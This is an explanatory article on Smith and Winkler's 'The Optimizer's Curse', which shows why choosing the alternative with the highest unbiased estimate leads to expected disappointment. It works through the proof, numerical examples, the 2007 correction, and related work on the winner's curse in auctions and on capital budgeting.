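# Smith and Winkler's "The Optimizer's Curse" (2006) and its antecedents in decision analysis

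## Why does choosing the highest estimate lead to disappointment when every estimate is unbiased?

When someone chooses the alternative with the highest estimated value, it will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. James E. Smith and Robert L. Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in their 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, and proved that it follows from very weak assumptions.

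Smith and Winkler's paper opens with an executive deciding whether to make an investment. A team of analysts recommends the project, saying that it is innovative and carries some risk but has a large positive expected net present value (the average of its possible profits and losses, weighted by their probabilities and discounted to today's money). The executive finds the analysis fair and leans towards accepting the recommendation, but remembers being somewhat disappointed after following similar ones. Smith and Winkler argue that the executive's doubt is justified even if the analysts were careful and honest.

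Smith and Winkler were both then at Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Smith had trained as an engineer and held a Stanford doctorate in engineering-economic systems, according to Rice Business' *James E. Smith*. Winkler's research has centred on probability forecasting and on Bayesian statistics, which combines new evidence with prior beliefs, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Bob Winkler*. Both worked in decision analysis, a method for making choices under uncertainty. The analyst lists the alternatives, assigns probabilities to the events that bear on them, puts a value on each outcome and calculates an expected value for each alternative. This may be a sum of money or an expected utility, which also reflects the decision maker's attitude to risk. The analyst then recommends the alternative with the highest figure. Smith and von Winterfeldt, in *Decision Analysis in Management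 Science* (2004), cite a count of 590 papers on decision analysis in the journal *Management Science* alone between 1954 and 2003. Smith and Winkler nonetheless thought that decision analysts did not properly appreciate what happens when people take these figures at face value.

### True values and value estimates

Suppose a decision maker has n alternatives. Each alternative i has a true value, μ_i, and the analysis produces an estimate of it, V_i. The true value is the expected value that an analysis would produce with unlimited time, money and computing power, not the profit that the alternative will eventually bring. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, the estimates come from a $50,000 consulting study, while calculating the true values might cost millions.

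Not everyone accepts the word "true" here. In *A Perspective on Modeling in Decision Analysis* (1978), Tani preferred to speak of "authentic" probabilities, because such a value is subjective and depends on what the decision maker knows. Two executives with different information could each pay for a complete analysis of the same oil field and arrive at different "true" values. Tani's explanation of the errors is still close to Smith and Winkler's: a limited budget forces the analyst to approximate, and the approximations misstate the chances of profit and loss. Smith and Winkler noted the objection but kept the word as natural and standard. The choice doesn't seem to affect their argument, which requires only that there be some fixed figure for the cheaper study to estimate.

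They next assume that the value estimates are conditionally unbiased:

E[V_i | μ] = μ_i for every i,

where μ stands for the whole list of true values. In words, hold the true values fixed and imagine repeating the limited study many times, with fresh errors each time; the estimates for any given alternative would then average out at its true value. This is generous to real analysts, some of whom have projects to promote. Luke Muehlhauser, who retells the argument in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, grants the assumption "too kindly". But the generosity serves a purpose. If disappointment follows even from unbiased estimates, then a record of disappointments does not by itself convict the analysts of bias.

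The decision maker picks the alternative i* with the highest value estimate, V_i*. Carrying it out yields a realised value, x_i*. The difference x_i* − V_i* is the postdecision surprise, a term Smith and Winkler took from earlier work by Harrison and March. The decision maker is elated if the surprise is positive and disappointed if it is negative.

A single surprise reveals very little. If a project will either earn $3 million or lose $1 million, with equal probability, its true value is $1 million. If the analysis estimated that value at $1.2 million, the surprise will be either +$1.8 million or −$2.2 million, and neither figure shows that the estimate was $0.2 million too high. The true value usually remains unknown even after the outcome is known. Over many decisions the luck in the outcomes averages out, and the average surprise tends towards the average of μ_i* − V_i*, which is the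 quantity of interest. In this example luck alone gives each outcome a standard deviation of $2 million, so it would take 400 such projects to reduce the standard error of the average to $0.1 million, half the size of the overestimate. An executive with only a dozen past recommendations to examine could hardly distinguish the effect from bad luck.

### The theorem and its proof

Smith and Winkler's theorem is that, if the value estimates are conditionally unbiased, then

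E[V_i* − μ_i*] ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the expected disappointment, the average amount by which the estimate of the chosen alternative exceeds its true value. To prove the theorem, let j* be the truly best alternative, the one with the highest true value, which the decision maker cannot identify with certainty. Whatever estimates the study happens to produce,

μ_i* − V_i* ≤ μ_j* − V_i* ≤ μ_j* − V_j*.

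The first inequality holds because no alternative has a higher true value than j*, so replacing μ_i* with μ_j* either raises the expression or leaves it unchanged. The second holds because no alternative has a higher estimate than i*, so replacing V_i* with V_j* means subtracting a smaller or equal number. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints the paper's set-up and gives the same argument with the signs reversed.

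Suppose three alternatives have true values of 10, 8 and 5, and the study estimates them at 9, 11 and 6. The decision maker chooses the second alternative, although the first is best. The three expressions are then 8 − 11 = −3, 10 − 11 = −1 and 10 − 9 = 1, in increasing order as in the proof. The chosen alternative brings a disappointment of 3, whereas the best one would have brought a pleasant surprise.

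With the true values held fixed, the expectation of the right-hand expression is E[μ_j* − V_j* | μ], which is zero because the estimate for j* is unbiased. The expectation of the left-hand expression can be no larger, so E[μ_i* − V_i* | μ] ≤ 0. This proves the theorem for one list of true values. Since the inequality holds for every list, it also holds on average over all of them.

The left-hand side need not be zero, even though every estimate is unbiased, because which alternative is i* depends on the errors. V_i* is the maximum of all n estimates, and the assumption of unbiasedness covers each estimate but not their maximum. The assumption does apply directly to j*, because the true values alone determine which alternative is j*. With those values fixed, j* is the same alternative whatever the errors are.

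The proof also makes no assumption about the form of the errors. They may be skewed or lumpy, larger for some alternatives than for others, and related to one another in any way. Smith and Winkler use the normal distribution to calculate the size of the effect, but the proof of its direction doesn't depend on it. The proof requires only that the estimate for the truly best alternative be unbiased.

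It also yields the exact condition under which the curse disappears. Adding up the gaps in the two inequalities gives

E[V_i* − μ_i* | μ] = E[μ_j* − μ_i* | μ] + E[V_i* − V_j* | μ].

The first term on the right is the expected loss in true value from not choosing the truly best alternative. The second is the expected amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the estimate for the truly best alternative. Neither can be negative, so expected disappointment is zero only if both are zero, and the second is zero only if the truly best alternative is certain to have the highest estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which explains the paper to data scientists, says instead that the decision maker must be certain to make the right choice. That is correct when a single alternative is truly best. When several share the highest true value, any of them can serve as j*, so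 their estimates must all be certain to tie for the highest. Choosing among equally good alternatives can therefore lead to disappointment even though none of them would be a wrong choice.

### Why selection turns unbiased estimates into optimistic ones

An alternative can rank highest because it is good or because the study has overrated it, so its top rank is evidence for both. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook by Russell and Norvig to the effect that errors fall on both sides of zero, and a rule that selects the highest estimate favours optimistic ones. Ben-Haim compares this to a student's best grade in a run of exams, which tends to be at the upper end of what that student usually gets.

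In Smith and Winkler's smallest example, two alternatives have equal true values, and the study is equally likely to estimate each one too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 1. If the errors are independent, the four combinations of high and low are equally likely, and at least one estimate is high in three of them. The estimate of the chosen alternative is therefore 1 too high with probability 75% and 1 too low with probability 25%, so the expected disappointment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

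Before the choice, the first alternative's error is as likely to be +1 as −1. If a coin toss settles ties, the error is +1 in three out of four cases in which the decision maker chooses that alternative, so it averages +0.5. In the cases in which the decision maker rejects it, the error averages −0.5. Each group makes up half of all cases, so the overall average is zero, as unbiasedness requires. Overestimates of the chosen projects are balanced, on average, by underestimates of the rejected ones. But the rejected projects are not built, so the executive never sees how much better than expected they would have been.

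This also answers a puzzle that a commenter raised on Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). A bias that appears only on selection seems to contradict the tower property of expectations, by which an average of conditional averages equals the overall average. The commenter's solution was that the choice depends on noisy estimates and is therefore random. Smith and Winkler explain the bias in terms of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader of Muehlhauser's essay reproduces. The estimates V are unbiased given the true values μ, but the decision maker knows V and not μ when choosing. The decision maker therefore needs the expected true value given the estimates, which unbiasedness given μ does not provide. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to calculate that expected value.

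Choosing the highest estimate can still be sensible. In the example with two equal alternatives, the decision maker loses nothing by doing so. Gelman says that the optimizer isn't necessarily making a bad decision, but that a naive estimate of the decision's value will be too high. That overestimate can distort later plans. In a case from the Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, a manager estimates demand for five possible products at between 35,000 and 58,000 units and launches the one with the highest estimate. The choice is sensible, but the manager then plans production, financing and marketing around demand of 58,000 units, which is probably too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, likewise separates finding the best treatment from estimating its effect, because people still need an accurate estimate to justify using the treatment and to set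 expectations.

### Correlated errors

The errors in the example have so far been independent, but in practice the estimates for different alternatives often share inputs. Smith and Winkler mention a study of strategies for one research and development project, which all use the same probability of technical success, and a study of ways to develop an oil field, which all use the same estimate of the oil in the ground. If the shared figure is too high, every alternative looks too good. The table shows the two-alternative example with independent errors and at the two extremes of correlation.

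| Errors in the two estimates | Error in the chosen estimate | Probability if independent | Probability if perfectly positively correlated | Probability if perfectly negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | +1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −1 and +1 | +1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −1 and −1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Expected disappointment** | | **0.5** | **0** | **1** |

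With perfect positive correlation, the two estimates are always equal, so the chosen estimate is too high exactly as often as it is too low. With perfect negative correlation, one estimate is always too high, and the decision maker picks it every time. In general, if the correlation is ρ, both errors are −1 with probability (1 + ρ)/4, and the expected disappointment is (1 − ρ)/2, which falls linearly as ρ rises.

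Only differences between the errors can affect the ranking. An error that adds the same amount to every estimate leaves the order unchanged, so the choice does not favour its positive values over its negative ones, and it averages out over many decisions. Shared inputs seldom affect every estimate equally. A probability of success that is too high adds more to a strategy with a large payoff than to one with a small payoff, so part of the error still affects the choice. Even so, Smith and Winkler expect value estimates to be positively correlated in practice, which should make the disappointment smaller than a calculation with independent errors suggests. When one alternative gains from an event that harms another, the errors can be negatively correlated, which should make the disappointment larger. For example, if one project pays when oil is expensive and another pays when it is cheap, an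 error in the oil price forecast in either direction will inflate the estimate for one of them.

Positive correlation does not make the estimates more accurate, though. In the extreme case, the chosen estimate still misses the true value by 1 every time. An executive who uses the same wrong estimate of a field's oil reserves to evaluate every alternative may be badly disappointed in that one field.

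## How large is the expected disappointment?

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on the true values and the errors. Smith and Winkler's main example has three alternatives, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. The true value is zero whichever alternative is chosen, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

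### Equal true values

The case of two alternatives shows why the expected disappointment is positive. The larger of two numbers equals their midpoint plus half the gap between them. The midpoint of the two estimates averages zero, but the gap is never negative. The difference between two independent standard normal draws has a standard deviation of √2, and its absolute value averages 2/√π, or about 1.13. The expected disappointment with two alternatives is half of that, about 0.56.

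For any number of alternatives, Ben-Haim works from the distribution of the highest estimate. If F(v) is the probability that a single estimate falls below v, all n independent estimates fall below v with probability F(v)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest estimate:

g(v) = n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ f(v),

where f(v) is the density of a single estimate. The factor n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ is small for low values of v and rises towards n for high ones, so it moves probability from low values to high ones. With three alternatives, the highest estimate is only about a thirteenth as likely as a single estimate to lie near −1, and almost three times as likely to lie near 2. It falls below zero only if all three estimates do, which happens one time in eight. The decision maker therefore overestimates the chosen alternative in seven decisions out of eight.

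Smith and Winkler give these figures for longer lists of equally good alternatives:

| Number of alternatives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected disappointment** | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

The second alternative adds 0.56 to the expected disappointment, while the eighth, ninth and tenth together add only 0.19. When a list of equally good alternatives grows to n, the newest has a one-in-n chance of getting the highest estimate. On a long list, the previous highest estimate is already high, so a newcomer that beats it usually does so by a small margin. Still, the expected disappointment keeps growing as alternatives are added. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Russell and Norvig's figure of about 2 for 30 alternatives, and standard results for the normal distribution give about 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

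All these figures are multiples of the standard deviation of the estimates, which measures the error in the study, not the riskiness of the projects. Doubling every error doubles the disappointment, but adding the same amount to every true value doesn't change it. For three equally good projects whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2 million, the expected disappointment is therefore about $1.7 million, whether each project is worth $5 million or $500 million. Improving the study enough to halve the errors halves the disappointment, while cutting the list from ten alternatives to five reduces it by only about a quarter.

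### Unequal true values and the 2007 correction

Smith and Winkler call equal true values "in a sense, the worst possible case", because the alternatives would be tied even with perfect estimates. They then give the three alternatives true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and keep the standard deviation of the errors at 1. As Δ grows, the decision maker is more likely to pick the truly best alternative, whose estimate is unbiased, and the expected disappointment falls.

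The paper as printed greatly exaggerated how fast the expected disappointment falls. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed that the figures were wrong, and on 9 February 2007 Smith and Winkler issued *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), in which they thank Nieman and attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model. The probabilities of a correct choice were right. The table shows some of the values of Δ that they list.

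| Δ | Probability of choosing the truly best alternative | Expected disappointment, as printed | Expected disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At Δ = 1, nearly two-thirds of the original expected disappointment of 0.85 remains, even though the decision maker now chooses correctly 73% of the time. The printed figure incorrectly implies that only about a quarter remains. Ben-Haim's lecture notes, dated twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the old numbers.

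A calculation by hand suggests what went wrong. At Δ = 2 the worst alternative hardly ever has the highest estimate, so ignore it and consider only the alternatives with true values of 2 and 0. The difference between their estimates has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The better alternative therefore ranks higher with probability Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The true value of the chosen alternative averages 0.921 × 2 ≈ 1.84. By the standard formula for the larger of two normal variables, the highest estimate averages √2 φ(√2) ≈ 0.21 more than this, where φ is the standard normal density. That makes about 2.05. Two subtractions are then possible:

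- 2.05 − 1.84 = 0.21, the corrected figure;
- 2.05 − 2.00 = 0.05, the printed figure.

The original simulation thus appears to have subtracted the true value of the best alternative instead of the true value of the one chosen. Smith and Winkler do not describe the error, so this is an inference from the arithmetic. But the same shortcut comes within 0.01 of both the printed and the corrected figures at every larger Δ they list, which would be very unlikely if the explanation were wrong.

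*Valuing Winners* calls the two differences the "global" and "selective" biases. The global bias is the winning estimate minus the best true value available, and the selective bias is the winning estimate minus the true value of the option selected. The selective bias exceeds the global bias by the regret, which is the true value lost by not selecting the best option. At Δ = 2 the expected regret is 2 − 1.84 = 0.16, which is the difference between the selective bias of 0.21 and the global bias of 0.05.

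If the explanation of the error is right, subtracting the printed figures from the corrected ones gives the expected regret for every Δ. Expected regret is zero when the alternatives are equal, because no choice is then worse than another. It rises to about 0.33 near Δ = 0.8, then declines as wrong choices become rare. Expected disappointment, unlike regret, is greatest when the alternatives are equal.

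Rare mistakes still account for much of the disappointment. In the two-alternative calculation at Δ = 2, the decision maker overestimates the chosen alternative by only 0.11 on average when it is the better one. When it is the worse one, which happens about 8% of the time, the average overestimate is 1.32, because only a large error could have put it first. Each case contributes half of the expected disappointment of 0.21.

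### Value added

The curse also affects the way analysts measure their own usefulness. Smith and Winkler, in *The Optimizer's Curse*, define the "value added" by an analysis as the estimated value of the alternative it recommends minus the estimated value of a default, meaning the current plan or whatever the decision maker would have chosen without the analysis. If d is the default, the estimated value added is V_i* − V_d, and the true gain is μ_i* − μ_d. On average the estimate exceeds the true gain by

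E[V_i* − μ_i*] − E[V_d − μ_d] = E[V_i* − μ_i*] − 0.

The second term is zero because the decision maker chose the default before the study, so the study's errors did not affect that choice. An unbiased estimate of the default therefore does not reduce the bias in the estimated value added, which is too high by the full expected disappointment.

Suppose the default is one of three equally good alternatives and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Switching from the default gains nothing, yet the estimated value added averages 0.85. It can never be negative, because the default is itself a candidate and the analysis recommends the alternative with the highest estimate. The overstatement is smaller when the alternatives' true values are far apart. If the default is worth 0 and the only other alternative is worth 2, the estimated value added averages 2.05 and the true gain 1.84, an overstatement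 of about 11%.

Smith and Winkler cite Clemen and Kwit's *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999* (2001), which used the company's records to estimate that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars over the decade. Clemen and Kwit wanted to fill a gap, because most decision analyses are one-off projects and organisations struggle to document what they gain from them. The optimizer's curse would inflate the billion-dollar figure to the extent that it rests on the analysts' estimates of the recommended alternatives rather than on profits that Kodak later earned. The inflation could be anything from a few per cent to a large share of the total, depending on how large the errors were and how close the alternatives were in value. The curse would not affect the other benefits that Clemen and Kwit report, such as more careful thinking about strategy and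 a better understanding of risk.

The overstatement accumulates across projects. If 100 analyses each overstate their value added by $1 million on average, the total is likely to be about $100 million too high, because random errors partly cancel in the sum but the average overstatement does not. Andrew Gelman describes the equivalent problem for decision trees in *The optimizer's curse*. His tree has many branches, each ending in a choice between two options. An analyst who picks the option with the higher estimate on every branch and then averages those estimates will overstate the value of the whole tree. If the two options on each branch are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the average will be 0.56 standard deviations too high, however many branches the tree has.

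### Measuring the effect in practice

Smith and Winkler expected the curse to be common in practice but, according to a summary of *The Optimizer's Curse*, thought it might be hard to demonstrate with real data. Luck in the outcomes is one obstacle, as the example of the executive with a dozen past recommendations showed. Another is that biased estimates can also lead to disappointment. Suppose a company finds that its projects have earned on average $1 million less than estimated. Unbiased analysts choosing from a long list of alternatives could produce that record, but so could analysts who exaggerate and a short list. To tell which, the company would have to know how its rejected projects would have turned out. If the estimates were unbiased, the rejected projects would on average have done better than estimated, whereas if the estimates were exaggerated, the rejected projects would tend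 to fall short too.

Few organisations keep even the simpler record. In INFORMS's *Analysis Placebos* (2009), the consultants Douglas Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson complain that users of decision methods usually measure whether people were satisfied with the process, and seldom whether the decisions turned out better. They quote Clemen, co-author of the Kodak study, who had found virtually no research comparing the results of decision analysis with those of other techniques. Hubbard and Samuelson want researchers to follow many decisions over a long period, with a control group, as in a drug trial. Such a study would show whether decision analysis improves choices, but measuring disappointment would also require a record of the estimates people relied on at the time.

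Technology companies are better placed because they can test a change to a website on randomly chosen users and then test it again. The second test gives an unbiased estimate of the winning change's effect, since its errors played no part in the selection. But *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls large-scale replications of this kind "prohibitively expensive".

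A simulation avoids the difficulty because its designers know the true values. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decision rules. All but two relied on a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under decisions that nobody had taken. To test this method, they simulated the placement of refugees in cities and designed the simulation so that no placement rule could raise employment above what random placement achieved. They nonetheless estimated gains of around 60% with the method, within the 22–75% range reported in studies of real refugee data.

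Not all of that 60% comes from the effect that Smith and Winkler described. Their theorem concerns unbiased estimates, whereas predictive models can be systematically wrong about some people in some places, and an optimiser will favour the placements that the model overrates. Bastani and colleagues show that choosing placements with one half of the data and evaluating them with the other may not help, since models fitted to the two halves can share the same bias. The simulation does not imply that the real gains were zero. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the refugee study teams re-evaluated its placements without relying on a predictive model and found gains.

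## Who had noticed the effect before 2006, and how does it differ from the winner's curse?

Oil companies encountered a problem closely related to the optimizer's curse decades earlier, when they bid against one another for drilling rights. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, Atlantic Refining won almost every lease it bid for at a Gulf of Mexico sale in the early 1960s, and the cost strained its budget for a couple of years. Managers asked the research department to prevent a repeat, so the researchers cut the bids for the next sale by about 30%. The geologists had also lowered their estimated chances of success, and the geophysicists had shrunk their targets, each group unaware of what the others were doing. The combined cuts were so deep that Atlantic bought nothing.

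Three of the company's researchers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, later simulated such auctions and published their reasoning in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), by which time the company had become Atlantic Richfield. They observed that since 1950 the Gulf had repaid the industry's investment at "something less than the local credit union". They attributed this to the wide variation in companies' estimates of the oil in a tract, since the highest bidder tends to be the one that has overestimated the oil most. A company's estimates could be right on average for all the tracts it bid on and still be too high for the ones it won. Oren and Williams examined this hypothesis with a formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) and found that it held much more generally.

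Capen and his colleagues also reported that in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 77% of the tracts the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up, and on 26% at least four times as much. In *The Winner's Curse* (1988), the economist Richard Thaler says these figures are consistent with overbidding but don't prove it. They measure how much the companies disagreed, not how much the winners overpaid.

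Thaler treats a lease sale as a common value auction, in which the prize is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much. In a private value auction, each bidder knows what the prize is worth to them, so winning gives them no reason to doubt their valuation. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, point out that most real auctions have elements of both. Someone bidding for a painting, for example, may want both to enjoy it and to resell it.

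Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. Suppose a company estimates that a lease is worth $10 million and wins it with a bid of $6 million. In the first version, the lease is worth $5 million, so the company loses $1 million. In the second, milder version, the lease is worth $8 million, so the company makes $2 million instead of the $4 million it expected. Only the second version resembles the optimizer's curse, because it depends on the gap between the estimate and the true value, while the first also depends on the bid.

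### Evidence from the laboratory and the oil fields

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran 48 sealed-bid auctions with 419 MBA students at Boston University. Each prize, such as a jar of 800 pennies, was worth $8, which the students did not know. They wrote down an estimate of its value and a bid, knowing how many people they were bidding against. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the winning bid averaged $10.01, or $2.01 more than the prize was worth. To reduce the influence of chance, Bazerman and Samuelson calculated each auction's winning bid as an average over all the groups of bidders they could have formed from the class.

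The results were uneven, with the average winning bid below $8 in 22 of the auctions and above $9 in 23. Kagel and Levin note that a handful of grossly inflated bids strongly affected the averages, and that the students received no feedback between auctions to learn from. In their own experiments they gave bidders some starting cash, told them how far their private estimates could be from the true value, and announced the results after every auction. Inexperienced bidders still lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine, where the theoretical equilibrium (each bidder making the best reply to the others) would have earned them $1.90. Two-fifths of them went bankrupt. Bidders with some experience made $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four but lost $0.54 in groups of six or seven. In a similar experiment that Thaler describes, construction managers, who bid for contracts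 professionally, did no better than students.

The oil leases are harder to interpret. Thaler cites a study by Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969, which lost their buyers an average of $192,128 each in present value. 62% of the leases were dry and only 22% were profitable. The number of dry leases alone doesn't show that companies overbid, since one large discovery can pay for several failures. The average loss is better evidence, but it depends on the discount rate and on assumptions about oil prices. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau examined the same sales with different assumptions and found that the companies would have made money even if real oil prices had stayed constant. But they also calculated that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by reducing all their bids, in Texaco's case to 15% of what it actually bid.

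Hendricks and his colleagues found losses on average in the auctions with seven or more bidders, as one would expect if winners ignored the curse. But according to Kagel and Levin, Hendricks's team preferred another explanation. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so companies may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected and overpaid only where more turned up. Some economists doubted that the companies had fallen for the curse at all, because experienced companies would have had to repeat an expensive mistake. Kagel and Levin mention a more cynical possibility, that talk of a curse helped the companies coordinate on lower bids. This gets some support from Capen, who recalled in AAPG Explorer that his vice-president for research saw publication of the strategy as "legalized collusion", since every company would gain if they all bid less. That motive doesn't make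 the statistical argument wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the industry's complaints as independent evidence for it. The experimental evidence that people can fall for the winner's curse is much stronger than the evidence from lease data that oil companies did.

### One prize or many alternatives

In an auction many bidders estimate one prize, whereas in Smith and Winkler's problem one decision maker estimates many alternatives. Andrew Gelman, replying to a reader of his post *The optimizer's curse*, says that the two have a similar mathematical structure. In one case they are identical. Suppose n companies estimate a lease worth μ, and company i's estimate is

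V_i = μ + e_i,

where the errors e_i are independent and average zero. If every company bids the same fraction of its estimate, the one with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is too high by the largest of the n errors. Now let a single decision maker estimate n alternatives that are all worth μ. The estimate of the chosen alternative is also too high by the largest of n errors. Three bidders therefore produce the same average overestimate as Smith and Winkler's three equal alternatives, 0.85 standard deviations.

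In a common value auction, the true values are always equal because every bidder is estimating the value of the same prize. An executive's projects usually differ in value, which makes the disappointment smaller than in the auction.

The bidder also has less information. A company sees its own estimate but not its rivals', so it must ask what the lease is worth on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. Kagel and Levin's experiments provide a simple formula. If each of n bidders receives an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance ε of the true value, and x is the highest of these estimates, then the expected value of the prize is

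x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1),

provided that x is not near the ends of the range of possible values. With an estimate of $100 million and a possible error of $20 million, a company should expect the lease to be worth $88 million if it wins against three rivals, and $85 million if it wins against six. Before the auction, its best estimate was $100 million in both cases. To make a profit it has to bid less still. In equilibrium each company bids about $80 million, and the winner's expected profit is $8 million with four bidders and $5 million with seven.

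Smith and Winkler's decision maker sees every estimate, but each is for a different alternative. If three companies with equally good studies value one lease at $9 million, $10 million and $14 million, anyone who saw all three figures would do better to rely on their average, $11 million, than on the highest. An executive choosing among three projects with those estimates can't average them, because a study of one project doesn't measure the value of another. The estimates for the other projects help only by indicating what projects of this kind tend to be worth.

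Rivals also make caution risky, because a company that lowers its bid may lose the lease. How far it should lower the bid depends on how the others bid. Capen told AAPG Explorer that many managers disliked his company's strategy of bidding around 30% of estimated value because they preferred winning leases to maximising profit. By contrast, an executive who subtracts the same amount from the estimate of every project still ranks them in the same order and loses none of them to a competitor.

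A buyer can also suffer a winner's curse without any rivals. In another experiment by Samuelson and Bazerman, which Thaler describes, a company considers buying a firm whose shares are equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the current owners. The shares are worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any offer that at least matches it. If they accept an offer of $60, the shares are worth at most $60 to them and $30 on average, which makes them worth $45 on average to the buyer. Any positive offer, if accepted, loses a quarter of its amount on average, yet over 90% of the subjects made one. Here an informed seller decides whether the sale happens, whereas an auctioneer selects the highest bid and Smith and Winkler's decision maker selects the alternative with the highest estimate. In all three cases, the mistake is to use an expected value calculated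 before the selection and ignore what the selection reveals.

Kagel and Levin complain that economists use "winner's curse" in two senses. Experimenters usually mean the failure to allow for the effect, while theorists often mean the gap between the naive estimate and the expected value given a win, even when bidders allow for it fully. Smith and Winkler's theorem concerns the theorists' kind of gap, which exists in the raw estimates whether or not the decision maker corrects them. More recent writers have blurred the names further. Bastani and colleagues, for example, use "winner's curse" for the overestimated gains from data-driven decisions that involve no auction.

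### Capital budgeting and the case for caution

Researchers in finance came closer to Smith and Winkler's problem, because they too considered a firm choosing among its own projects. Brown published a two-page note in 1974 on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects. He returned to the argument in 1978, and Smidt took it up in 1979. According to Rasmusen's summary in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (1992), the estimates for adopted projects look too optimistic because firms don't adopt the projects with low estimates. In *A Note on Bias in Capital Budgeting Introduced by Stochastic Life* (1983), Chen and Manes cite a later article by Brown for the same point, that overestimation leads firms to accept doubtful projects and underestimation leads them to reject sound ones.

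These firms accept every project that clears a hurdle, so they may accept several. Suppose half of a firm's proposals are worth $1 million and half $3 million, each estimate is equally likely to be $2 million too high or $2 million too low, and the firm accepts any project with a positive estimate. The $3 million projects always pass, with estimates of $5 million or $1 million, and their errors cancel out. The $1 million projects are close enough to the hurdle that they pass only when overestimated, with an estimate of $3 million, so they cause all of the bias. The average overestimate across accepted projects is (2 − 2 + 2)/3, or about $0.67 million.

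Chen and Manes studied a different cause of disappointment. An analyst who calculates a project's value from its expected life, ignoring the chance that it will end earlier or later than expected, usually overstates that value. This is because discounting makes the income lost if the project ends early worth more than the income gained if it ends late. For a project expected to last five years, at a discount rate of 10%, the overstatement was about 1.6% in most of their examples and 15.2% in the most extreme. This error would affect even a firm considering only one project. Smith and Winkler exclude such errors by assuming that estimates are unbiased.

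If adopted projects tend to disappoint, managers may have good reason to set a higher threshold for proposals than the estimates seem to justify. Miller argued for such caution with examples in 1978 and 1987, and Rasmusen developed a general model. Critics of American managers had complained that some companies required pre-tax returns of 30% or more when their actual returns were below 20%. Rasmusen showed that a high threshold could maximise profits even if managers were rational and did not worry that their staff exaggerated.

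In his main example, a firm's current policy is worth 100 and new policies average 90. Their true values vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors in the staff's unbiased estimates have the same standard deviation. With equal spreads and normal distributions, the expected value of a new policy lies halfway between the average of 90 and its estimate, y. The firm should therefore switch only if

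(90 + y)/2 ≥ 100, or y ≥ 110.

A proposal estimated at 104 looks better than the current policy, but its expected value is only 97. Rasmusen shows that the threshold for adopting a proposal rises with the size of the estimation errors and with the gap between the current policy and the average new one.

| Average value of new policies | Threshold if errors have a standard deviation of 5 | Threshold at 15 | Threshold at 40 |
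|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 102 | 120 | 242 |
| 90 | 101 | 110 | 171 |
| 95 | 100.6 | 105 | 136 |

More successful firms should be more cautious. If the current policy is worth 120 instead of 100, the threshold in the main example rises from 110 to 150. This assumes that the firm knows what its current policy is worth. Rasmusen notes that the case for caution would disappear if that value were as uncertain as the values of the new policies. He also assumes that the current policy is better than the average new one, because the firm probably chose it after investigating several. A firm whose current policy is worse than the average new one should abandon it.

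### Disappointment in organisations and what was new in 2006

In organisation theory, J. Richard Harrison and James March described the effect in 1984 in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*, published in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. They argued that people who choose the alternative that looks best should expect disappointment even when their estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler acknowledged both Harrison and March's work and Brown's.

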